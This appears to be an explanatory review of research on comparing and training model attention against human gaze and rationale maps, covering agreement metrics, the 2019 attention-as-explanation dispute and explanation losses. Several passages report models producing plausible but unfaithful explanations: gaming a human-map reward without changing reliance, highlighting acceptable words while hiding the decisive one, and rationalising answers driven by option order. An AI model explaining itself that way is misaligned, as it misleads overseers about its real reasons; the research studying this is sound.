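# Should models be trained to attend where humans attend?

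## What is compared when a model's attention is set against a person's?

Training a model on human attention means using records of where people look, or of what they mark as important, alongside the usual labels. An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled pictures. With human attention maps, it also learns which parts of each picture people looked at, uncovered or marked, and training penalises it for relying on other parts. Researchers have applied the idea to photographs, medical scans, written text and questions about images.

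*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) compares two heatmaps of the same chest X-ray, one showing where radiologists looked and the other showing which regions most affected a neural network's outputs. The study used 91 X-rays that five radiologists had each read while an eye tracker followed their gaze. To make the gaze heatmap, the researchers drew a soft round blob at every fixation (a moment when the eye rests on one spot), weighted it by how long the fixation lasted, and added the blobs together. They computed the other heatmap from a network they had trained to assign 14 diagnostic labels to such X-rays. Some difference between the heatmaps is to be expected, even though they look like the same kind of thing, because a radiologist looks in many places to rule things out, whereas the network's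 map should highlight only places where a change in the image would change the output.

Researchers disagree about whether the network's map should resemble the radiologist's. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, expect more human-like models to be more predictable, easier to interpret and less prone to shortcuts. Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data but not where the model will be used, such as a mark that only one hospital adds to the corner of the film. However, a model may also use patterns that people cannot see but that reliably predict the label, and restricting it to human evidence would discard that information. A model rewarded for a human-looking map may also learn to produce one without changing what it relies on. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness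 vs. Plausibility*, raise a similar worry about language models, whose explanations of their own answers may become more convincing but less accurate.

### Recording where people look

Eye tracking is the most direct method, but it is laborious. For *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (2021), Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues had one radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays over two months, at most 30 per session, while an infrared tracker recorded his gaze. Each session began with a nine-point calibration, and the team inserted images of a single white dot to measure how far the recorded gaze was from the dot. The radiologist dictated his reports as he looked, so his gaze can be matched to his words. He did not know the reason for each exam. Radiologists in a hospital usually do, and knowing it may affect where they look.

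A cheaper method hides the image and records what people choose to uncover. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues showed online workers a blurred picture with a question about it and asked them to use the mouse to sharpen the regions that would help them answer. About 800 workers produced maps for nearly 60,000 picture-question pairs. To choose among versions of the task, the team showed the partly sharpened pictures to other people, who at best answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, against 80.0% for people who saw the original picture. The maps evidently kept most of what a person needs to answer. But the 78.7% came from a version that also showed the first group the answer, so those workers were marking regions that supported an answer they already had.

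The maps that Fel and colleagues used come from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. One player marks the parts of an object that seem important for recognising it, and a partner tries to name the object from those parts alone. In ClickMe, which supplied maps for 196,499 images, the partner is a neural network, so players may have learned to mark what the network responds to. For text, the usual record is the human rationale. For example, an annotator who labels a film review as negative also highlights the words that justify the label.

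These are not all measurements of one quantity. *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared six measures on the same 25 photographs: ratings of how recognisable a small patch is, the ability to notice that a dot has moved, memory for a dot's position, and eye tracking under three different instructions. The three eye-tracking maps correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86, but the memory maps correlated with them at only 0.14 to 0.17. Experts doing the same task also differ. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), the gaze paths of five radiologists over 41 chest X-rays correlated at 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

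### What comes out of the model

A network has no gaze to record, so researchers have to pick a quantity to stand in for it. One candidate is the attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. In a simple text classifier that uses attention, the network turns each word *t* into a list of numbers *h*ₜ, called its hidden state. It scores the words and rescales the scores into weights αₜ that are positive and sum to 1. The prediction depends on the weighted sum Σ αₜ*h*ₜ. The network computes the weights whenever it makes a prediction, so getting them takes no extra computation, which helps explain their popularity.

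The alternative is an attribution map (or saliency map), which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. An input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, or how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, the method behind the X-ray heatmaps above, instead uses gradients at a late layer of the network. It averages the gradient over each feature map in that layer, sums the maps weighted by those averages, and keeps the positive part. The result is coarse and smooth, rather like a gaze map. Occlusion covers a patch or deletes a word, runs the model again, and measures how much the output changes.

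The choice of attribution method can affect agreement with people more than the choice of model. Across the networks that Langlois and colleagues tested, the attribution method explained 35.9% of the variance in this agreement, the architecture 25.3% and the training set 1.5%. A model's success at a task also doesn't establish which attribution map is right. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several architectures to predict people's ratings of an image's authenticity. Architectures that predicted the ratings about equally well gave maps that agreed only weakly with one another.

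### The 2019 dispute over attention weights

Attention weights and attribution maps can disagree because the weight on a word applies to its hidden state, which in most networks already carries information about neighbouring words. They can also disagree because each position contributes its weight multiplied by its vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds little.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) made the disagreement a public issue. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. They used Kendall's τ, a correlation that equals 1 when two lists rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for a set of newsgroup posts. When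 they replaced the recurrent part with a layer that handles each word separately, the film-review figure rose to about 0.65, as one would expect if the mixing of words in the hidden states caused much of the disagreement.

Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would leave a prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the network had put most weight on "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap of the weights misleads anyone who reads it as the reason for that prediction.

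Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the existence of another explanation does not make the given one false, and that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights one review at a time after detaching them from the network that computes them. They argued that a proper alternative would be a whole model trained to make the same predictions with different weights. They trained such models, and on film reviews one scored 0.905 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1), against 0.902 for the original. But its weights worked poorly in a simpler classifier that handles each word in isolation. That classifier scored 0.700 with the alternative model's weights, 0.905 with the original ones and 0.863 with equal weights on every word. So the original weights carried information about which words matter, even though a full network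 could predict just as well with different ones. On some tasks, attention made little difference to accuracy. Forcing the weights to be equal on a news-topic task lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the kind of explanation one wants. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that people who want to know which inputs actually mattered to the output use methods designed to identify them.

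Work on newer models has mostly added to the doubt about raw weights. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a pattern in which uninformative items draw very high attention. In LLaMA and similar language models, the first token (the first word or word fragment, or a start marker) has the maximum weight in 98% of attention heads, the units that compute the weights. In image models, the excess weight falls on patches of background. A common explanation is that the weights must sum to 1, so a head must still put weight somewhere when no token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern is useful because it stops the network from over-mixing information across tokens. Under either explanation, the weight is a bad guide to importance. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in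 Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the vector that the weight multiplies is 3 to 10 times smaller at the first token than is typical, so a weight of 0.6 there adds about as much as a weight of 0.06 to 0.2 elsewhere.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% and found little or no benefit to the models' predictions. However, they confirmed the increase only at short range, and some of the null results concern longer distances. Attention weights can still be useful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods combining them with gradients generally do better than attention alone.

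### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a standard statement of the distinction on which the 2019 dispute ended. It separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. They also hold that human judgement can measure only plausibility. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

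Each property can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, consider text classifiers with two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that receives only those words. The selected words count as a faithful explanation because nothing else reaches the predictor. But the selector could pass on commas for one label and full stops for the other, which would look meaningless to a reader. To test whether such codes are a real possibility, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one published system, it recovered the film-review verdict 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this does not prove that the predictor uses the code.

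The same paper gives an example of the opposite failure. A review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, but adds that the writer was disappointed that it was so short. A selector that has learned from human rationales which words people like to see might base the verdict on "Iran" but pass on "disappointed" as the highlight. The highlight would then match what a person would have chosen while hiding the word that determined the verdict.

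Written explanations can fail in this way too. Agarwal and colleagues describe a language model that was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With the options in one order, it chose B, "plausible", and its explanation was that throw-ins are common in football. When the experimenters swapped the options, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and its explanation was that midfielders do not usually take throws. Each explanation seems sensible on its own, but neither mentions the position of the option.

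A score for agreement with a human attention map therefore measures plausibility. It is evidence of what the model relies on only to the extent that the model's own map is faithful, which has to be tested separately, for example by deleting the highlighted parts of the input and checking whether the output changes.

### Scoring the agreement

Most comparisons use rank correlation. Das and colleagues shrink both maps to a grid of 14 by 14 cells, rank the 196 cells in each map from least to most attended, and correlate the ranks. They do this because a single setting can make a model's attention sharply peaked or diffuse without changing the order of the cells. With *n* cells, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a cell's two ranks, Spearman's version is

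ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

If two maps rank four cells in the same order except that the top two are swapped, then Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model cannot score perfectly against them. Researchers therefore often divide a model's score by the agreement between different people, called the human ceiling. Fel and colleagues split their participants into random halves 1,000 times, correlated the two halves' maps each time, and used the mean correlation, 0.66, as the ceiling.

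Suppose a model's map correlates with the human map at 0.22 and the ceiling is 0.25. Since 0.22/0.25 = 0.88, a paper could report that the model reaches 88% of human agreement. The percentage is high because the people barely agree among themselves. One ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the other (0.22² ≈ 0.048), but a reader may well take the 88% to mean that the model and people rely on largely the same regions. Against a ceiling of 0.66, the same model would score 33%.

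The ceiling depends on the formula used to estimate it. Re Depaolini and Hasson start from the agreement *r* between two halves of the group, estimate the reliability of the whole group's average as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and take the square root. In classical test theory, that is the highest correlation a noiseless predictor could reach with a noisy average. If the 0.25 in the example is an agreement between halves, the reliability is 0.40, the ceiling is 0.63, and the model reaches 35% of it instead of 88%. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), which compares models with brain activity, also warns that the percentage depends on the denominator, but two ways of normalising ranked its models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.985). Such percentages are probably safer for ranking models within a study than for judging how human-like any of them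 is.

Another problem is that people tend to look at the middle of an image, where photographers put the subject and where the lungs and heart are on a chest X-ray. A map that ignores the image's content can therefore score well, as the following figures from the chest X-ray study and from Das and colleagues show.

| Map scored against people's maps | X-rays, raw | X-rays, corrected | Image questions, raw | Image questions, corrected |
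|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.623 | not given |
| One that ignores the task | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| The best from a model | 0.437 | 0.029 | 0.264 | 0.114 |

For the X-rays, the map that ignores the task is a plain outline of the lung region, and it matched the radiologists as well as another radiologist did. For the image questions, it is a prediction of where people look when they have no question to answer. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues subtract each map's correlation with the average gaze over all X-rays, while Das and colleagues drop every human map that correlates positively with a central blob. Both corrections remove the advantage of the map that ignores the task. Fel and colleagues ran a similar check with the average of all their human maps, and only 42 of their 84 networks beat it.

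The corrected X-ray scores also need careful interpretation. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that a network's map can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's does. Scores of 0.029 and 0.028 support this, but both are close to zero, the score of a random map. On a second corrected measure, where chance is 0.5, the radiologists still scored higher than the network, 0.558 to 0.529.

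### Three claims to keep apart

Agreement scores are relevant to three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that models rely on the same parts of the input as people do. The second is that training can produce this match, usually through an explanation loss, which penalizes differences between the model's map and the human one. The third, and most important, is that matching people makes a model better or safer, for instance more accurate on data unlike its training data or easier to oversee.

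Three claims need separate evidence: that a model attends where people do, that training can make it do so, and that this training improves accuracy because of where people looked. A model's attention can match people's merely because the object is in the middle of the picture. A match produced by training may hold only for the attribution method used in the training penalty, and disappear when the map is computed with a different method. Even a real gain in accuracy may have nothing to do with where people looked. To test this, researchers can train a second model on maps with no human content and see whether its accuracy improves as much.

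## Do models look where people look?

In 2016, systems that answered questions about pictures were trained only to answer correctly, so any resemblance between their learned attention and people's was, in the words of Das and colleagues, "simply fortuitous". Das and colleagues compared two such systems' attention maps with maps they had collected from online workers. The Stacked Attention Network answered 58.9% of questions correctly, and its maps correlated with people's at 0.249. The newer Hierarchical Co-Attention Network answered 62.1% correctly. Its three maps, based on the question's individual words, its phrases and the whole question, had correlations of 0.246, 0.256 and 0.264. The highest was about 42% of the human ceiling.

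Das and colleagues noted that the newer, more accurate system matched people slightly better, and hoped that later systems would confirm the trend. The evidence was thin, because they had only two systems and the newer one's word-level map matched people no better than the older one's map. After they corrected for the centre of the picture, the older system scored 0.038 and the newer one's best map scored 0.114. The newer system's attention followed the relevant parts of the picture, but only weakly.

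### Eighty-four image classifiers

Six years later, a much larger comparison found the opposite trend. Fel and colleagues tested 84 networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Most were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture. Ten were vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use attention weights to pass information between them. They computed each network's input gradient on each picture, correlated it with the map from the ClickMe game, and divided the correlation by the human ceiling of 0.66.

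DenseNet121, a convolutional network, matched people best, at 38% of the ceiling, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of the pictures correctly but reached only 22% of the ceiling. BagNet33, which classifies from small local patches and gets only 63% right, also reached 22%. People had mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings.

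*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later overview, reports that the trade-off remains when the maps are shrunk 16-fold. Smoothing alone therefore does not remove it, although input gradients are noisy and newer architectures might have noisier ones. The trade-off also appears with maps from Clicktionary, in which both players are human, so it does not depend on ClickMe's use of a neural network as the partner. However, these comparisons all use a single attribution method.

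Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that needs no attribution map. Two observers can agree on which parts of a picture matter and still use them differently, so the researchers tested how people and networks use those parts to decide what they see. They took 100 pictures of animals and 100 of other things, and revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important, against a background of noise. The 199 online participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and press a key for "animal" or "not animal", and nobody saw the same picture twice. The researchers gave the same pictures to the networks and counted an answer as "animal" whenever the network's top category was an animal. They then plotted accuracy against the share of important pixels revealed, and compared how quickly the curves rose.

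The more accurate networks again matched people less well, and BagNet33 matched them best. A standard vision transformer used the revealed pixels less efficiently than people did. Because the experiment uses only the networks' answers, the trend is harder to dismiss as a fault of gradient maps. But fragments of a picture on a noisy background are unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliar input rather than a different way of recognising ordinary pictures.

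Fel and colleagues give two explanations for the trend, which they consider equally likely. The first is that recent networks have surpassed people's accuracy on ImageNet by using evidence that people do not use. They are cautious about this because ImageNet's labels contain errors, and a network can gain accuracy by predicting those errors. The second is that recent networks have become better at exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. The first explanation is a reason not to train networks on human attention and the second is a reason to do so, but the agreement scores look the same in both cases. Fel and colleagues favour such training and propose a method, the neural harmonizer, that raises agreement.

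### Newer evidence on the trade-off

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extend the finding to agreement with primate perception and brain responses. They report that on three benchmarks, agreement used to rise as networks became more accurate, but has levelled off and in some cases is falling as networks reach or pass human accuracy. Linsley and Serre also worked on the 84-network study, so this is not an independent replication.

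*EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports a similar tension in a different kind of model, along with a way to reduce it. The model is a classifier that sees an image only through a short series of glimpses, each a sharp crop with coarse surroundings, and chooses where to take the next one. It learns from category labels, without gaze data. Because the glimpses are its only input, their positions show what it could have used more reliably than an attribution map does.

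Pan and colleagues compared versions of the model on small photographs for which they had human gaze records. They scored each version's agreement with human gaze, correcting for people's tendency to look at the centre. A version with a strong feature extractor, but without the two parts that regulate the glimpses, had 70.0% accuracy and a gaze score of −0.023. A version with those two parts but no strong extractor had 62.4% accuracy and a gaze score of 0.057. The full model beat both, with 79.8% accuracy and a gaze score of 0.064. For comparison, a system trained to predict human gaze scored 0.068. Stronger feature extraction seems to make the glimpses less human-like, probably because a model that recognises more from each glimpse depends less on choosing the next one well. But the full model's results suggest that a model can become more accurate without agreeing less with human gaze.

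### Captioning models with flat attention maps

Vision-language models take in pictures and produce text. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of such a model makes its attention resemble people's. They trained four models by pairing each of two encoders with each of two decoders. The encoder turned the picture into a list of numbers for each of 196 patches, and was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder wrote the caption word by word, and was either an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one word to the next, or a Transformer, which uses attention weights to draw on all the earlier words at once. All four models had the same training data and settings.

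Forty-nine students viewed 200 photographs of scenes with people in them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Twenty-two of them described the scene, and the other 27 said what one person in the photograph was paying attention to. The models did the same tasks. The correlation between the decoders' attention weights and the students' fixations reached 81–89% of the human ceiling for LSTM decoders and 47–74% for Transformer decoders. The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variance in agreement, and the choice of encoder 9%.

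The ceiling in the description task is only 0.248, so the best model's correlation of 0.222 is 89% of the ceiling. The LSTM decoders' maps were nearly flat, with attention spread over the equivalent of about 195 of the 196 patches. The Transformer decoders' attention covered the equivalent of 91 to 148 patches, while the students' gaze covered 26 when they described the scene and 18 in the social task. A nearly flat map can still score well because a rank correlation uses only the order of the patches. A patch that gets 0.0052 of the attention ranks above one that gets 0.0050, just as it would if it got ten times as much.

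The LSTM maps also changed little with the task. For the same photograph, an LSTM model's maps for the two tasks correlated at 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the encoder. The students' average maps correlated at 0.66, and the Transformer models' maps at about 0.35. Christian and colleagues regard the Transformers' stronger response to the task as the more human-like behaviour. However, the Transformers' maps changed much more with the task than the students' did, and the LSTMs' correlations are closer to the students'.

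A flat map that hardly responds to the task might get its score from giving slightly more weight to the middle of the picture. Christian and colleagues tested this by scoring some much simpler maps and recomputing every score after controlling for average gaze position.

| Map, as % of the human ceiling | Social, raw | Social, centre removed | Description, raw | Description, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
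| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| Vision transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, Transformer decoder | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| Vision transformer encoder, Transformer decoder | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Outline of the people in the picture | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |
| Strength of edges | 67 | 53 | 80 | 66 |
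| Molmo (7 billion parameters) | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |

In the description task, all four trained models scored below the average gaze on the other 199 photographs, which contains no information about the photograph being scored. In the social task, they scored below a plain outline of the people. With the centre removed, even a map of edges matched the students' gaze in the description task better than any of the four models did. The LSTM decoders still scored higher than the Transformer decoders, although the difference was no longer statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. The LSTM decoders were also smaller, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of decoder type from that of size.

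The last two rows are for models that other organisations trained on far more data. Molmo kept most of its agreement after the correction, which suggests that a large model can match human gaze for reasons other than centre bias. But Qwen3.5, which is slightly larger, lost half of its score in the description task. Each figure comes from the one attention head that best matched people, out of 784 in Molmo's case, so it doesn't describe the whole model.

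The ranking also depends on which human measurement the researchers use. When they used the same attention maps to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs, the encoder made a clear difference and the choice of decoder had no significant overall effect, the reverse of the gaze result.

### Training without labels

The way a network is trained can affect its agreement with people, even when the architecture stays the same. *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2024) trained 36 vision transformers on the same ImageNet pictures. Half learned to predict the labels, and the rest learned by DINO, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. A "student" network sees small and large crops of a picture and learns to give the same output as a "teacher" network that sees only the large ones.

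The researchers then ran a 77-second video of 12 clips with human characters through every network. They took each attention head to be looking at the patch with the highest attention weight, and compared these positions with the recorded gaze of 104 viewers. The 12-layer self-supervised networks were the only group whose distance from typical human gaze did not differ significantly from that of the non-autistic adults. The label-trained networks were much further from typical gaze at every size tested. This fits the results of Fel and colleagues, since it suggests that learning to predict ImageNet's labels draws a network's attention away from where people look.

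The match is only partial, though. Yamamoto and colleagues used the five attention heads in each network that came closest to human gaze, and a 12-layer network has 72. Of 144 heads from the most human-like layers, 24 favoured faces, 92 covered whole bodies and 28 covered the background. The face heads were the most human-like group, but they focused on a face 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. In a scene of two boys talking, adults looked back and forth between them, while the attention heads mostly stayed on the boy whose face appeared larger. The networks received one frame at a time, so they had no information about movement.

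In a second set of films, the match between the heads and human gaze held for drama, weakened for cartoons and was weakest for nature documentaries. The heads also picked out the odd item in artificial displays, such as one shape of a different colour, so they do more than detect faces. Still, much of their agreement with people probably comes from a preference for faces, because the test films were ones in which people mostly watch faces.

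### Birds, X-rays and faces

*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, by Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), compares a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer, and Vision Mamba, which reads image patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. It uses three kinds of picture: birds that 25 novices had learned to tell apart, chest X-rays that one radiologist had read, and faces that 20 people had viewed freely. All the networks learned from labels alone.

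| Correlation with human gaze | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (Grad-CAM) | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

The convolutional network did best on birds and faces, but each architecture needed its own attribution method, so the table compares pairs of network and method. The method clearly matters, because replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM raised the same convolutional network's correlation on X-rays from 0.15 to 0.35. The X-rays also have no human ceiling, since only one radiologist's gaze is available.

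Vision Mamba went from worst to best on the X-rays when the maps were compared by Jensen-Shannon similarity. This measure treats each map as dividing up a fixed amount of attention and calculates how much the two divisions overlap, with 1 meaning they are identical. Vision Mamba scored 0.82, against 0.55 for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM and 0.48 for the vision transformer. Stefani and colleagues conclude that Vision Mamba finds the right region but gets the intensities within it wrong.

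A less favourable explanation is that any broad map will overlap with any other broad map, whether or not the model has found the right region. Suppose a radiologist's gaze divides over four regions as 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model's map divides as 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The correlation is zero, but the similarity is 0.985 because both maps are fairly even. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate of the three models on the X-rays, at 63.6%, compared with 78.5% for the convolutional network and 81.3% for the vision transformer.

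The same problem affects another result from Stefani and colleagues. When they kept the vision transformer's internal layers fixed and trained little more than its final layer, its map's similarity to the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but its correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to −0.04. It is therefore doubtful that the map became any more human-like, although they interpret the result as a gain in interpretability with a loss of accuracy, which fell from 81.3% to 73.8%.

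### Driving and reading

People shift their attention as a situation develops, which a still picture cannot capture. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) showed 30 drivers short clips from 100 traffic videos, half of which ended in an accident, and asked whether an accident was about to happen. They asked five vision-language models from 2025 the same question. The drivers' F1 score rose from 0.46 in the earliest clips to 0.88 in the last ones before the event. The score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

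Ryu and Wallraven ranked seven kinds of object, such as vehicles, people and road surface, by how much attention the drivers gave each. They made the same ranking for InternVL-3, the most accurate of the models whose internals they could inspect. At every stage, the model agreed with the drivers less than the drivers agreed with one another. In example clips where the drivers' priorities stayed the same, the model's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.62 to 0.95. The match was weaker when their attention shifted to something new, such as an overpass or a road sign.

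They also checked whether the model's attention matched people's more closely on the videos it judged more accurately. It did in only one of six conditions, ordinary driving with a prompt that told the model what to watch. The average correlation in that condition was 0.48 on the high-accuracy videos and 0.36 on the others. None of the three accident conditions showed a difference, though one should have appeared if the model needed human-like attention to predict accidents. Brightening the regions where drivers had looked improved the inspectable models' scores by about 4%, compared with 7% for a written instruction.

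Studies of reading usually measure human attention by how long the eyes rest on each word. In *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024) used eye movements recorded while people either judged the sentiment of film reviews or identified relations between the things named in a sentence. They trained language models for the same two tasks and correlated the gradient for each word with the time people had spent on it. On sentiment, the correlation for the base version of BERT, an early language model, was 0.61 after training on the task, 0.55 before that training, and 0.24 with random weights.

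Random weights cannot reflect any understanding of the text, so part of the agreement must have a simpler source, which may be word length. Wu and colleagues add up the gradients of the pieces a model splits a word into, and long words tend to have more pieces and take longer to read. The rise from 0.24 to 0.61 is better evidence that the model learned something about which words matter to readers.

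As with images, more accurate models did not agree more closely with people. The larger version of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, were more accurate than the base version, but their agreement with readers on sentiment was only 0.57 and 0.47. The models also matched accurate readers no better than inaccurate ones. BERT's agreement with individual readers averaged 0.41, compared with 0.61 for the group's average, so it reflects what readers have in common more than how any one of them reads. All of these models are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for much larger ones.

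### From agreement to reasoning

Even after the correction for the centre, a high score shows only that a model's map and people's attention fall on the same regions. The model may use different features there. On the face pictures, the convolutional network's maps correlated with human gaze at about 0.7, but Stefani and colleagues observed that people looked mainly at the nose and around the eyes, while the network's maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. Both areas are near the middle of the face, so coarse maps of them overlap heavily. Even if the maps overlapped perfectly, a person might recognise a cat by the shape of its face and a network by the texture of the fur in the same place. Fel and colleagues therefore tested how the evidence is used as a separate question from where it is.

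A low score does not show that the model's reasoning is poor. Das and colleagues point out that if a region is enough to answer a question, so is any larger region that contains it. A model asked which animal is in the picture can attend to the cat and half the sofa and still have what it needs. Several separate regions may also each be enough. Human gaze also includes searching. Christian and colleagues note that people have to explore a photograph to find what is worth describing, while a model takes in all 196 patches at once, so the two could attend to different places even if they based their descriptions on the same things.

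Researchers can test whether a mismatch matters by covering a region that the model's map highlights and people ignore. If the output changes, they can check whether the feature in that region still predicts the label in pictures from another source. If it does, it may be real evidence that people overlook. Otherwise, it is a shortcut. An agreement score can help researchers decide which regions to test first.

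## How are models trained on human attention, and what gains are reported?

To train a model on human attention, researchers usually add the explanation loss, which penalises differences from the human map, to the ordinary classification loss. Training then makes the sum as small as possible:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss.

The classification loss is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and λ sets the weight of the explanation loss. Training is ordinary when λ is 0, and the labels have little effect when λ is very large. The human maps are used only to compute the loss, so the trained model can run without an eye tracker.

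### Penalising gradients outside the marked region

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) presents an early version of this loss. One of its motivating cases is a hospital model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients. Asthma patients did do better in the data, but only because hospitals gave them better care. A doctor would know this and could use the loss to correct the model.

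The annotator marks what the model should not use. For one training example, let *A*ᵢ be 1 if the annotator considers input *i* (a pixel, say) irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let *ŷ*ₖ be the probability that the model gives to class *k*. The explanation loss is

Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)².

The derivative is an input gradient, computed on the log probabilities. A pixel marked as irrelevant adds the square of its derivative to the loss, so a derivative of 0.3 adds 0.09. An unmarked pixel adds nothing, whatever its derivative. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients on irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge them on relevant ones. Even a relevant pixel may have a small gradient when the model is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

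Their main test used pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level without squares.

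In another dataset, two rules both gave the right answer, and the network learned the same one every time. Marking the pixels for that rule on about 5% of the images made it learn the other rule. This is good evidence that the penalty can change what a network relies on, at least when the network is small and another rule works equally well.

λ is hard to choose by the usual method of trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, because those data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equal in size. In their test, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

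These experiments leave open how well the method works with real human marks. The researchers planted the grey squares themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels to mark. They also recovered the lost accuracy without human marks, by training a network, treating the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and training again. One round was enough on the digits, but some networks began to use the squares again in later rounds. An expert would still have to choose among the results. The researchers also note that shrinking the gradients on all inputs can improve accuracy on new data, so part of a gain from human marks could come from smaller gradients in general.

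### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues compares the whole gradient map with a human map, so it also rewards large gradients in the right places. Let *g* be the network's gradient map for a picture and φ the map from the ClickMe game. The explanation loss is

Σᵢ ‖ *z*(*P*ᵢ(*g*))⁺ − *z*(*P*ᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖.

*P*ᵢ makes a series of smaller, blurrier copies of each map. Then *z* standardises each copy to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so that only the above-average parts of each map count. The loss adds up the distances between the two maps over all the copies.

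Standardising is necessary because gradients and clicks have different units. Gradients of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 and click rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so they match perfectly in the loss. Without this step, a network could lower the loss by changing the overall size of its gradients without changing their pattern. Standardising also removes the difficulty that had deterred Ross and colleagues from rewarding relevant gradients, since only relative sizes now matter.

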